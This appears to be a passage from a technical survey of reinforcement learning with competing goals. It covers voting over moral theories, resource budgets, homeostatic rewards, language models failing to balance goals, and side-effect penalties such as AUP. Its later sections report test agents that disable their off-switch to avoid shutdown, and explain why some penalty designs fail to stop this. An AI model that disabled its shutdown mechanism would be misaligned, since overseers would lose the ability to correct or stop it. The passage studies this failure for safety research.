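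Zhang and colleagues show that, for any weights, the best way to use a fixed set of policies is to pick the one with the highest weighted return. The ensemble therefore helps an agent learn the options that weighted sums can select better, but it still can't reach a compromise that no weights favour. The tests compare policies over whole episodes, so they don't show what happens when an owner changes the weights halfway through one.

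### Several networks for competing needs

Animals have to keep food, water and other bodily variables near healthy levels, and serving one need often means neglecting another for a time. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg and colleagues used a gridworld version of this problem to compare two agents. One used a single deep Q-network for all its needs. The other had a separate learner for each need and chose the action with the highest Q-value summed across the learners.

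The agent with separate learners learned faster, performed better when the researchers disturbed its environment, and needed less of the random exploration that designers normally have to program in. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the learners may itself produce exploration. When hunger sends the agent towards food, for example, the thirst learner gains experience of a part of the grid where it would not have sent the agent.

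The method they used, greatest-mass Q-learning, adds up the values of learners that are each trained as if they alone controlled the agent. The same combination trapped Pac-Boy. Their agent may have escaped the trap because its needs kept changing. If hunger grows faster than thirst while the agent waits between food and water, the two are unlikely to stay balanced for long. This wouldn't help an agent whose goals don't become more urgent over time.

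A follow-up by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments and again found that an agent made up of subagents was much better at satisfying its needs overall. In both studies, success meant keeping all the variables near their targets over time, so the results are less informative about cases where the agent can satisfy only one need and must give up the other for good.

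Dulberg and colleagues noted that adding Q-values was a crude way to coordinate the learners. They suggested training another agent to adjust the weight of each need as circumstances change.

### Letting reward functions vote

Adding Q-values makes sense only if they are in comparable units. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) addresses the case where rewards have no common scale. Its rewards represent moral theories. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while deontology, in the paper's simplified version, counts only harm that the agent causes. Each theory has a credence, which is the designer's degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its rewards.

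In Nash voting, each theory is a learner with a budget of votes for the episode. At every step, each theory votes for or against each action, and its votes reduce its remaining budget. The votes are weighted by the agent's credence in each theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn to use their budgets strategically.

Variance voting removes the strategy. The agent computes each theory's votes from its Q-values, which it learns with local Sarsa because Q-learning would be too optimistic:

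$$v_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \bar{Q}_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\bar{Q}_i(s)$ is the theory's average Q-value over the actions in state $s$, and $\sigma_i$ is the spread of its Q-values across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence $C_i$, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. Once the spreads stop changing, this amounts to choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values, with weights $C_i/\sigma_i$.

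Ecoffet and Lehman tested Nash voting and variance voting in gridworld versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent intervenes. In the classic version, the agent can switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won regardless of $X$, because each theory used its whole voting budget on the only decision. When an episode contained two such decisions and the number of people at risk in the second was not known in advance, the theories saved votes for it. Under variance voting, the outcome depended on $X$ even with one decision.

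Another version offered a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing:

| Action | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting never selected the switch, apart from minor training artefacts, because the stronger theory's preferred action always won. Variance voting selected it when the credences were fairly close. If ten people are at risk and we calculate the spread from this decision alone, variance voting selects the switch for any utilitarian credence between about 23% and 88%. Nash voting did sometimes reach the compromise when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they were facing.

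Variance voting had a different weakness, to which Nash voting was immune. The researchers added a "doomsday" button to the classic problem, and pressing it gave a reward of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Pressing it was never the best choice under either theory, but adding it made the agent switch tracks less often. The button greatly increased the spread of the utilitarian values. Variance voting divides by this spread, so the difference between one death and ten shrank to almost nothing. In the same one-decision calculation with ten people at risk, utilitarianism needs a credence above 50% to win without the button and above about 77% with it.

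These failures are partly unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that any deterministic system in which no single voter dictates the outcome has at least one of two faults. It sometimes chooses an option that everyone likes less than another, or it lets an unchosen option affect the result. Variance voting has only the second fault. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting has only the first, but they don't prove it. They also found that Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable equilibrium during training.

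Over a long episode, the two voting systems treat a goal with little support differently. Under variance voting, a theory with a credence of 40% loses the same two-way choice every time it comes up, if the stakes are equal for both sides. Under Nash voting, it can save its votes for the decision that matters most to it, such as one that would make its goal unattainable. But if it runs out of votes before that decision, it has no influence until the episode ends. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that theories might learn to exploit this by creating situations that force their rivals to use up votes, but they did not test this.

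## Goals that draw on the same limited resource

Goals that are otherwise independent can still compete for the same time, energy or material. If $x_i$ is the amount that goal $i$ receives and $B$ is the budget, the only link between the goals is the condition

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \le B$$

If the budget covers everything the goals can use, the agent can treat each goal separately. If the budget is smaller, the best way to divide it depends largely on how each goal's return grows with its share.

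### Dividing ten units

Suppose an agent has 10 units of a resource to divide between two goals, and each unit earns a reward of 1 for the goal that receives it. If the rewards are added with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, giving everything to the first goal scores 5.1, an even split scores 5.0, and giving everything to the second scores 4.9. An agent that maximizes this sum will give all 10 units to the goal with the larger weight, however small the difference.

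Now suppose each goal returns the square root of the units it receives. With equal weights of 1, an even split returns $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{5} = 4.47$, compared with $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ for spending everything on one goal. Changing the weights now moves the division gradually:

| Weight on goal 1 | Units to goal 1, proportional returns | Units to goal 1, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | any division is equally good | 5.00 |
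| 0.51 | 10 | 5.20 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6.92 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9.88 |

If each goal's reward grows with the square root of the resource it receives, every goal with a positive weight gets some of the resource, because the first small amount raises the reward so steeply. Soft maximin imposes a similar curve even when each goal's own reward is proportional to the resource it receives. But if partial progress on a goal is worth nothing, as with the battery robot's goals, splitting the resource evenly may achieve neither goal.

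Spending on one goal also lowers the value attainable for the other. Under the square-root rule, each goal starts with an attainable value of 3.16. After the agent spends 5 units on goal 1, the attainable value of goal 2 falls to 2.24, even though the agent has changed nothing else that goal 2 depends on.

### Putting a price on the resource

At the best division, one more unit would add the same amount to either goal. Under the square-root rule, a goal that already has $x$ units gains about $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ from one more unit, which is 0.224 when $x = 5$.

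The designer can reach the same division by charging for the resource. Each goal takes more units as long as they add more than they cost. At a price of 0.20, each goal takes 6.25 units, and the total of 12.5 exceeds the budget. At 0.25, each takes 4, and 2 units go unused. At 0.224, each takes 5, which uses the whole budget. This price equals the value per unit of a small increase in the budget, and economists call it a shadow price. It suits agents with a separate learner for each goal, because the learners can share a budget using only the price, without other information about each other.

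### Keeping one goal above a floor

Instead of choosing weights, a designer can set a minimum for one goal and maximise the other. A robot's owner may know how clean the kitchen has to be without knowing how many weeds a clean kitchen is worth. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi V_1^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_2^\pi \ge c$$

where $c$ is the floor. A common way to solve the problem is to add goal 2's surplus or shortfall to the score, multiplied by a number $\lambda \ge 0$:

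$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_1^\pi + \lambda\,(V_2^\pi - c)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is a weighted sum with weights 1 and $\lambda$, so a standard algorithm can find the best policy. The designer's program then compares goal 2's return with the floor and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(c - V_2^\pi)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The multiplier acts as a price on goal 2's return. It rises while goal 2 is short and falls when goal 2 has more than it needs. In the square-root example, a floor of 2.5 on goal 2 takes 6.25 units. With a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 1, the updates go as follows:

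| Multiplier | Units to goal 2 | Return on goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| 1.264 | 6.15 | 2.48 |
| 1.284 | 6.22 | 2.49 |
| 1.291 (limit) | 6.25 | 2.50 |

Goal 1 gets the remaining 3.75 units and returns 1.94. The final multiplier is about 1.29, so a small increase in the floor lowers Goal 1's return by about 1.29 times that increase.

The method works less well with proportional returns. If goal 2 needs 4 units, the best division is 6 and 4. But the agent gives everything to goal 1 when the multiplier is below 1 and everything to goal 2 when it is above 1. The multiplier keeps crossing 1, so the agent alternates between these extremes. Its average allocation over many updates can meet goal 2's floor, but neither extreme does so without waste.

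The floor also applies only to the expected return, so an owner who needs 4 units every day has to write a different constraint. One option is to add the remaining budget and the amount goal 2 has received so far to the state, then forbid any action that would leave too little to reach the floor. This constraint directly keeps the goal attainable, but it requires a model of how much the goal will need.

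*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) compares safety goals to constraints and performance goals to the quantity being maximised. In this view, many safety goals should be soft constraints, which an agent may trade off a little and whose weight grows exponentially with the size of the violation. Others should be hard constraints that the agent can't trade for performance but can still trade off against one another.

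### When the floors can't all be met

Suppose the designer sets a floor of 3 on goal 1 and a floor of 2 on goal 2. Under the square-root rule, meeting these floors takes 9 and 4 units, or 13 in total. The agent has 10 units, so it can meet either floor but not both.

With one multiplier for each floor, at least one goal is always below its floor and the multipliers grow without limit. This growth is a useful warning sign, but if the agent has a third goal with no floor, it eventually leaves that goal with almost none of the resource.

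The designer needs a rule for dividing the shortage:

| Rule | Units | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the first floor, then help goal 2 | 9 and 1 | 3.00 and 1.00 |
| Meet the second floor, then help goal 1 | 6 and 4 | 2.45 and 2.00 |
| Make both goals equally short | 7.18 and 2.82 | 2.68 and 1.68 |

Equal shortfalls meet neither floor, even though they may look fairest. If the floors are the amounts of water that two plants need to survive, the robot should save one plant, because equal shortfalls would kill both. Narrowly missing both floors may be the best available outcome when they are production targets.

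### Many tasks, one budget

Some problems, called weakly coupled decision processes, have hundreds of tasks that are independent except that they share a limited resource. Solving such a problem as a single process is usually impossible, since just 20 tasks with 10 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998) treated each task as its own small process and used the separate solutions to divide the resource. Their method is approximate, but it handled problems with thousands of tasks.

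Later methods often coordinate the tasks with a price. Each task $i$ has its own state $s_i$, and an action $a$ uses $c_i(s_i,a)$ units. Without discounting, the task's value at price $\lambda$ is

$$V_i^\lambda(s_i) = \max_a \left( R_i(s_i,a) - \lambda\, c_i(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_i^\lambda(s_i')\right] \right)$$

If the tasks together use too much of the resource, the penalty per unit, $\lambda$, goes up. Any policy that stays within the budget $B$ incurs a total penalty of at most $\lambda B$, so the best possible total return is at most $\sum_i V_i^\lambda + \lambda B$. A designer can use this bound to see how far an approximate policy might be from the best one.

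For example, suppose a robot has energy for four attempts in total at three repairs, worth 10, 6 and 2, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If the robot must commit to a plan in advance, successive attempts at the first repair add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 to the expected return. Attempts at the second add 3 and then 1.5, and the first attempt at the third adds 1. The best plan is two attempts at each of the first two repairs, for an expected return of 12. A penalty of 1.4 per attempt produces the same plan. The third repair gets no attempts because the first would add less than the penalty.

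The robot does better if it sees each result before choosing again. It then always works on the most valuable unfinished repair, and its expected return rises to about 14.1. Half the time, it reaches the third repair with at least one attempt left. But the price doesn't guarantee any attempts for the least valuable goal. If the owner wants a guaranteed chance at the third repair, the robot has to set aside an attempt for it, which would reduce the fixed plan's expected return by only 0.5.

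### Needs with a set point

For some goals, more is not always better. An animal needs a certain amount of water, and drinking far beyond that is harmful. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward around such needs. Each need has a set point $h_i^*$ and a current level $h_i$. The animal's drive is a measure of how far its internal state $H$ is from the set points:

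$$D(H) = \left( \sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n \right)^{1/m}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ control the shape of the measure. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

When $n$ and $m$ are both 2, drive is the straight-line distance to the set points. The next table shows the value of one more unit of food or water in this case.

| Shortage of food | Shortage of water | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water |
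|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first row, food earns almost four times as much reward as water because the animal is much further from its food set point. As the animal eats, the reward for food falls and the reward for water rises, so the neglected need becomes more attractive without any change to the weights. This effect depends on the constants. If both are 1, the drive is the sum of the shortages, and supplying a missing unit earns 1 regardless of which shortage is larger.

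Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. We can see why by adding up the discounted rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent can't change its initial drive, so it maximises its return by keeping future drive low. It also can't increase its return by making itself thirsty and then drinking, because the loss comes first and discounting shrinks the later gain.

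An agent that plans ahead under this reward will drink its fill before a well runs dry, because its return includes future thirst. An agent that responds only to its largest current shortage may reach the well when it is already empty. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that an agent in a simulation with two resources and fatigue learned to walk straight to both. By 8,000 iterations, it had started to approach its set point for the second resource.

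### Learning when to change priorities

The drive formula fixes in advance how priorities respond to shortages. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had an agent learn the response instead. They first trained a controller to act according to a list of weights it is given. They then froze it and trained a second network to choose the weights from the current state. The second network's only reward was 1 for each step the agent survived.

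The main test uses a 3 × 3 grid with one fruit tree and one battery box. The agent starts with 6 units of energy, and every action uses one. Fruit counts towards achievement, and a battery restores energy. The agent can also ask for help, which ends the episode safely. Running out of energy also ends the episode, but with an achievement penalty of 10.

| Policy | Steps survived | Fruit collected | Episodes in which it asked for help |
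|---|---|---|---|
| Learned priorities | 14.97 | 1.37 | 64% |
| Energy first while batteries remain, then achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 | 100% |
| Best fixed weights, 0.5 each | 12.88 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Trained only to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 | 3% |

Averaged over 200,000 episodes, the agent with learned priorities survived about two steps longer than an agent with any set of fixed weights. It survived one step fewer than the agent trained only to survive, but collected far more fruit.

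I think the result is weaker evidence for learning the priorities than it looks. A one-line handwritten rule gets about four-fifths of the improvement over fixed weights, and the learned network seems to have found much the same rule, since 93.3% of the states in which it gave all its weight to achievement had no batteries left. The survival comparison also favours the learned agent, because the fixed-weight agents were not trained to stay in the game and nearly always ended their own episodes by asking for help. They also collected more fruit. Still, the two handwritten rules show how much timing can matter. The better one secured energy first, which kept fruit attainable for longer, whereas agents that switched priorities according to their current energy survived only 11.81 steps.

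Liu and colleagues also built a larger version with a safety goal and random dangers. The agent put nearly all its weight on energy in 38% of the states it visited, on safety in 25% and on achievement in 13%, and mixed the goals in the rest. On average, it survived 14.81 steps and collected 0.76 fruit, while an agent trained only to survive lasted 16.26 steps and collected 0.03 fruit. Survival times varied widely, with standard deviations above 9 steps for both agents.

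### Grid worlds with bounded needs

Pihlakas's benchmarks test whether standard agents can learn to stop consuming once they have enough. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 area for 400 steps. In some versions, food adds to its score. In others, the agent loses points whenever its food level is outside a healthy range. Another version adds drink, which has its own healthy range.

Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms in nine configurations, for about a million steps each, and repeated this 100 times. The comparison also included GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, which received the observations as text and replied with an action. It had one practice episode with visible rewards and one test episode without them. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

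| Benchmark | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a healthy range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with healthy ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| One food tile, two agents | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

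When more food was always better, the best agents collected it as well as the handwritten rules did. When the goal was to stay within a healthy range, they did no better than random actions, even though the handwritten rules scored well. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, with a best score of −169.57 for food and drink.

These scores don't show that balancing two needs is the hard part. Adding drink as a second need roughly doubled both the losses of the failing agents and the gains of the handwritten rules, which is what we would expect if the agents had already failed with only one need. The averages also don't separate overeating from starvation. Agents that act randomly rarely find the food, yet they score about as badly as agents that know where it is.

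In the regrowth benchmark, eating now leaves the agent less food for later, because food grows back more slowly when little is left and not at all once it is gone. An agent that acted at random scored highest because it took a while to reach the food, which spread over the map in the meantime. A short-sighted agent rewarded for eating now has no reason to wait deliberately.

### Competition between agents

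In the last benchmark in the table, two agents share a single food tile and only one can eat at a time. Each earns points for eating and for letting the other eat. GPT-4o mini was the only learning system with a positive score, but that result comes from one run.

If a single agent saves a unit of the resource for its second goal, the unit is still there later, but if another agent can take it, the first may lose the option that waiting was supposed to preserve. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, point out more generally that the trade-offs open to one agent depend on what the others do. Their example is two neighbouring traffic lights, each balancing the flow of cars against fairness between queues. Whether one light can let more cars through without being less fair depends on how many cars the other sends it.

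Researchers have proved that there is always an outcome in which each agent's policy is Pareto-optimal given the policies of the others, but that outcome isn't necessarily good. For example, two agents might each grab food early because the other will, even if both would gain from taking turns. A designer can apply the same penalty per unit of the resource used to every goal within one agent, but when agents have different owners, somebody has to get all the owners to accept a common penalty.

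### Language models sharing out a budget

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave language models only the numbers. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku through ten 100-step trials of each test. At every step, the model received the current levels and its last rewards as text and replied with the amounts to consume.

One test closely resembled the division of 10 units. The model chose how much to harvest for each of two goals, with a cap on the total per step. Both goals had diminishing returns, so balancing them was the better strategy, and the rewards the model saw reflected this. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in their post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that both models frequently put everything into one goal. An explicit hint about balancing helped considerably, but some runs still failed after a balanced start.

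Another test gave the models two needs, each with its own target level, and no shared budget. Both models largely succeeded when they had only one such need. With two, they often drove one far past its target and sometimes stopped correcting the other as it drifted. Scarcity can't explain this failure, since serving one need took nothing from the other.

The failures typically began after a period of competent behaviour, well before the conversation filled the model's context, and the models seldom recovered. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from training rewards that were added together, which would make it acceptable to concentrate on one goal, or that a model may start copying its own recent answers. The second seems to fit the timing better, because a few one-sided answers in a row would become a pattern to continue, but the experiments test neither explanation.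 Some trials went well to the end, and without failure rates it is hard to judge how serious the problem is. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers recommend reading individual runs instead of relying on averages. If a model gives the entire resource to the first goal in half of its runs and to the second in the other half, its average allocation is balanced even though no single run is.

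## Penalising actions that make other goals unattainable

Penalising an agent for using energy or flour protects other goals only from the loss of that resource. A robot can also make a goal unattainable by breaking a vase or wedging a crate into a corner, and no designer can list every such accident beforehand. Impact penalties are a more general remedy, in which the agent pursues one primary goal and loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals.

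Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed such a penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in *Conservative Agency*. Their motivation was that designers rarely get a reward function right the first time and have to correct it after watching what the agent does. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine under the first version, the correction comes too late. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue whatever reward the designers eventually settle on.

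### How AUP works

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$ alongside the primary reward $R$. The agent never pursues the auxiliary rewards, but it learns Q-values for each of them. The penalty for an action $a$ in state $s$ is the total change in these Q-values compared with the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

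The vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss. Because the size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, the agent divides it by the total value that it would keep by doing nothing:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Loosely, it expresses how wrong the designer thinks the primary reward might be.

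For example, suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase on the shortest path, and the designer has given it three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of doing nothing | Q-value of stepping round the vase | Q-value of walking into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Return to the charger | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

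Stepping round the vase changes the values by 0.04 in total, and walking into it changes them by 0.84. Dividing these changes by the scale of 2.00 and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$ gives penalties of about 0.01 and 0.28. The robot is penalised more for walking into the vase only because one of its auxiliary goals happens to require a vase.

The agent can learn the Q-values for the auxiliary rewards and for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ at the same time. It updates them after each move by ordinary Q-learning, and Turner and colleagues prove that they converge. The penalty is a modal reward in Skalse and Abate's sense, but because the agent uses learned Q-values, the designer does not have to list by hand the states from which each goal is reachable.

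The penalty is still a sum, so a large loss on one goal can count the same as small losses on many. If 30 auxiliary goals are equally attainable, making one of them impossible adds $0.67/30$, or about 0.02, to the penalty, the same as making all 30 slightly harder. Like any measure that tracks goals one at a time, the penalty can also miss an action that leaves two goals attainable separately but not together.

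The units of the auxiliary rewards matter too, though less than in a plain weighted sum. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 10 doesn't change the penalty, because the differences and the scale they are divided by grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward weakens the penalty, because it raises the scale but not the differences. A designer can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead.

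### What finishing costs

In most of the test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, for a reward of 1. After that it can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every auxiliary Q-value for the finishing move is 0. The penalty then equals the scale, the fraction is 1, and the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}} = 1 - \lambda$$

With $\lambda$ above 1, finishing is worth less than doing nothing, so the agent never finishes. At the default of 0.67, finishing gives a net reward of 0.33. In the vase example, breaking the vase would reduce that by 0.28. If the designer raised $\lambda$ to 0.75, finishing would give a net reward of 0.25 and the penalty for breaking the vase would be 0.315, so the robot would stay where it was if the only route led through the vase.

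To choose $\lambda$, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent begins to do its job. This is safe only if the agent's first useful behaviour is also harmless.

Finishing incurs a penalty because it ends the agent's own opportunities, and the penalty is the same whether the room is intact or destroyed.

### Choosing a baseline

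In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated two choices that any impact penalty involves. One is the baseline, the state with which the agent compares the current state. The other is the measure of how far the two states differ.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works as long as only the agent changes the environment. But in a sushi restaurant, a customer eats the dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. This makes many states unreachable, and the agent loses reward even though it did nothing. The agent therefore has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

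With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the present state with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi either way, so there is no penalty and no reason to interfere. A different problem appears when the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent loses reward for it at every step. The agent therefore earns the most by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting.

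AUP's formula uses a stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step. AUP therefore penalises each change once, when the agent makes it, and the rescued vase is part of the baseline from then on. The penalty for doing nothing is always 0.

This short memory can do harm, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent leaves the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for opening the door if it looks far enough ahead, but once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome. Closing the door then doesn't reduce the agent's penalty, so it walks on. Under the inaction baseline, the default outcome is an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to go back and close the door, which is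 why Krakovna and colleagues recommend that baseline.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did earlier, but closing the door undoes an accident, while putting the vase back undoes the purpose of the task. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted.

### Measuring the difference

Earlier methods measured how hard it was to get back to the baseline state. Once that state is out of reach, the penalty is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares how reachable every state is:

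$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(\rho(s';x) - \rho(s;x),\ 0\right)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline state, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The reachability $\rho(s;x)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps that the fastest policy takes from $s$ to $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already at $x$ and 0 if it can never reach $x$. In effect, the penalty treats each state as an auxiliary goal and counts only reductions in reachability relative to the baseline.

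Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in a world much like the Sokoban task, where the agent can push a box into a corner or take slightly longer to push it to the side. Neither move can be undone exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. With the older measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines. With relative reachability or AUP's measure, it took the safer route under all three. For each penalty, the researchers picked the weight that gave the best score on a hidden measure of what they really wanted, which a real designer could not do.

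### Gains, losses and delayed effects

Designers want an agent to be good at whatever turns out to be the right goal, but they must also be able to correct its goal. Turner and colleagues therefore penalised agents for becoming more capable. Suppose doing nothing leads to shutdown. A switched-off agent can't achieve any goal, so an agent that hides from its designers has much higher auxiliary values than one that stays put. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. When Krakovna and colleagues tested an off-switch with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled it, whereas agents penalised for any change left it alone. The researchers warned that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about good changes.

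AUP can even discourage the agent from keeping a goal attainable. Suppose the battery robot has 6 steps of charge left, goal A needs 6 steps and goal B needs 5. If the robot does nothing, A becomes unattainable and B stays attainable, so the Q-values are 0 and 1. If it takes a step towards A, both are 1. The penalty and the scale are therefore both 1, and the robot loses the full $\lambda$ for keeping A attainable. If only losses counted, the same step would incur no penalty. AUP protects only the goals that would stay attainable if the agent did nothing.

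Delayed effects need separate treatment. The Q-value of waiting assumes that the agent will act as well as possible for the auxiliary goal from the next step on, the same assumption that trapped Pac-Boy in the middle of the maze. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. The penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the second step. If disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at a discount factor of 0.996.

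The remedy is a rollout, in which the agent uses a model of the world to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues took a discounted average over all later moments, so that their penalty would also cover effects that appear after any fixed horizon.

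### Five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In Options, the agent can wedge a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a pacing person. In Correction, it can disable its off-switch. Offset has the vase on the belt. In Interference, the agent can block a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned a primary reward of 1 for reaching the goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. The experimenters also kept a hidden score, which subtracted 2 from this reward if the agent caused the side effect. Success therefore scored 1 without the side effect and −1 with it, while failure without the side effect scored 0. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

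Each of the 30 auxiliary rewards assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so the rewards carried no information about crates, people or switches. A model-free agent, which learns without a model of the world, trained for 6,000 episodes and acted at random in the first 4,000. Its hidden score is an average over 50 trials. The other penalised agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and the AUP agents among them reused the auxiliary Q-values that the model-free agent had learned.

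| Agent | Baseline | Changes that count | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning | Stepwise | Gains and losses | None |
| AUP, model-free | Stepwise | Gains and losses | Correction |
| AUP, planning | Starting state | Gains and losses | Correction, Interference |
| AUP, planning | Inaction | Gains and losses | Offset |
| AUP, planning | Stepwise | Losses only | Correction |
| Relative reachability, planning | Inaction | Losses only | Correction, Offset |
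| Ordinary Q-learning | None | None | Options, Damage, Correction |

Most failures match the incentives described above. Relative reachability failed exactly where the AUP agents that used its baseline and its losses-only rule failed, so Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five worlds if it used their design choices. Random rewards don't explain AUP's better results here, but they reduce the computation it needs. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or a million values for a world of 1,000 states, whereas AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

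Correction is the only one of the five worlds where two things the designers might want are incompatible. The agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and it needs more than two steps to reach the goal. The experimenters counted shutdown as the right outcome, so the best possible score was 0.

A rough calculation suggests why the planning agent let itself be shut down. With a rollout, disabling the switch changes the auxiliary values by about their full total, which gives a penalty of about 0.67. Finishing adds another 0.67, so the agent would get $1 - 0.67 - 0.67 = -0.34$, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The model-free agent compares only one step ahead, so its penalty for disabling the switch is almost zero, and it disabled the switch and went on to the goal. It left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, where it had no reason to reach the goal anyway.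 If a designer gradually lowered $\lambda$ until this agent started working, its first useful behaviour would include disabling the switch.

The discount factor also mattered. When it is low, the auxiliary values depend mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so every step changes them and incurs a large penalty. In Options, the best discount factor was about 0.996. With values closer to 1, the agent took too long to learn the auxiliary values.

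### Rewarding future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar rule from the reason people mind side effects. A broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. They assumed that after the present task the agent will get a second, unknown one, which starts from the state in which the first one ended. The agent receives a bonus for being able to do it:

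$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

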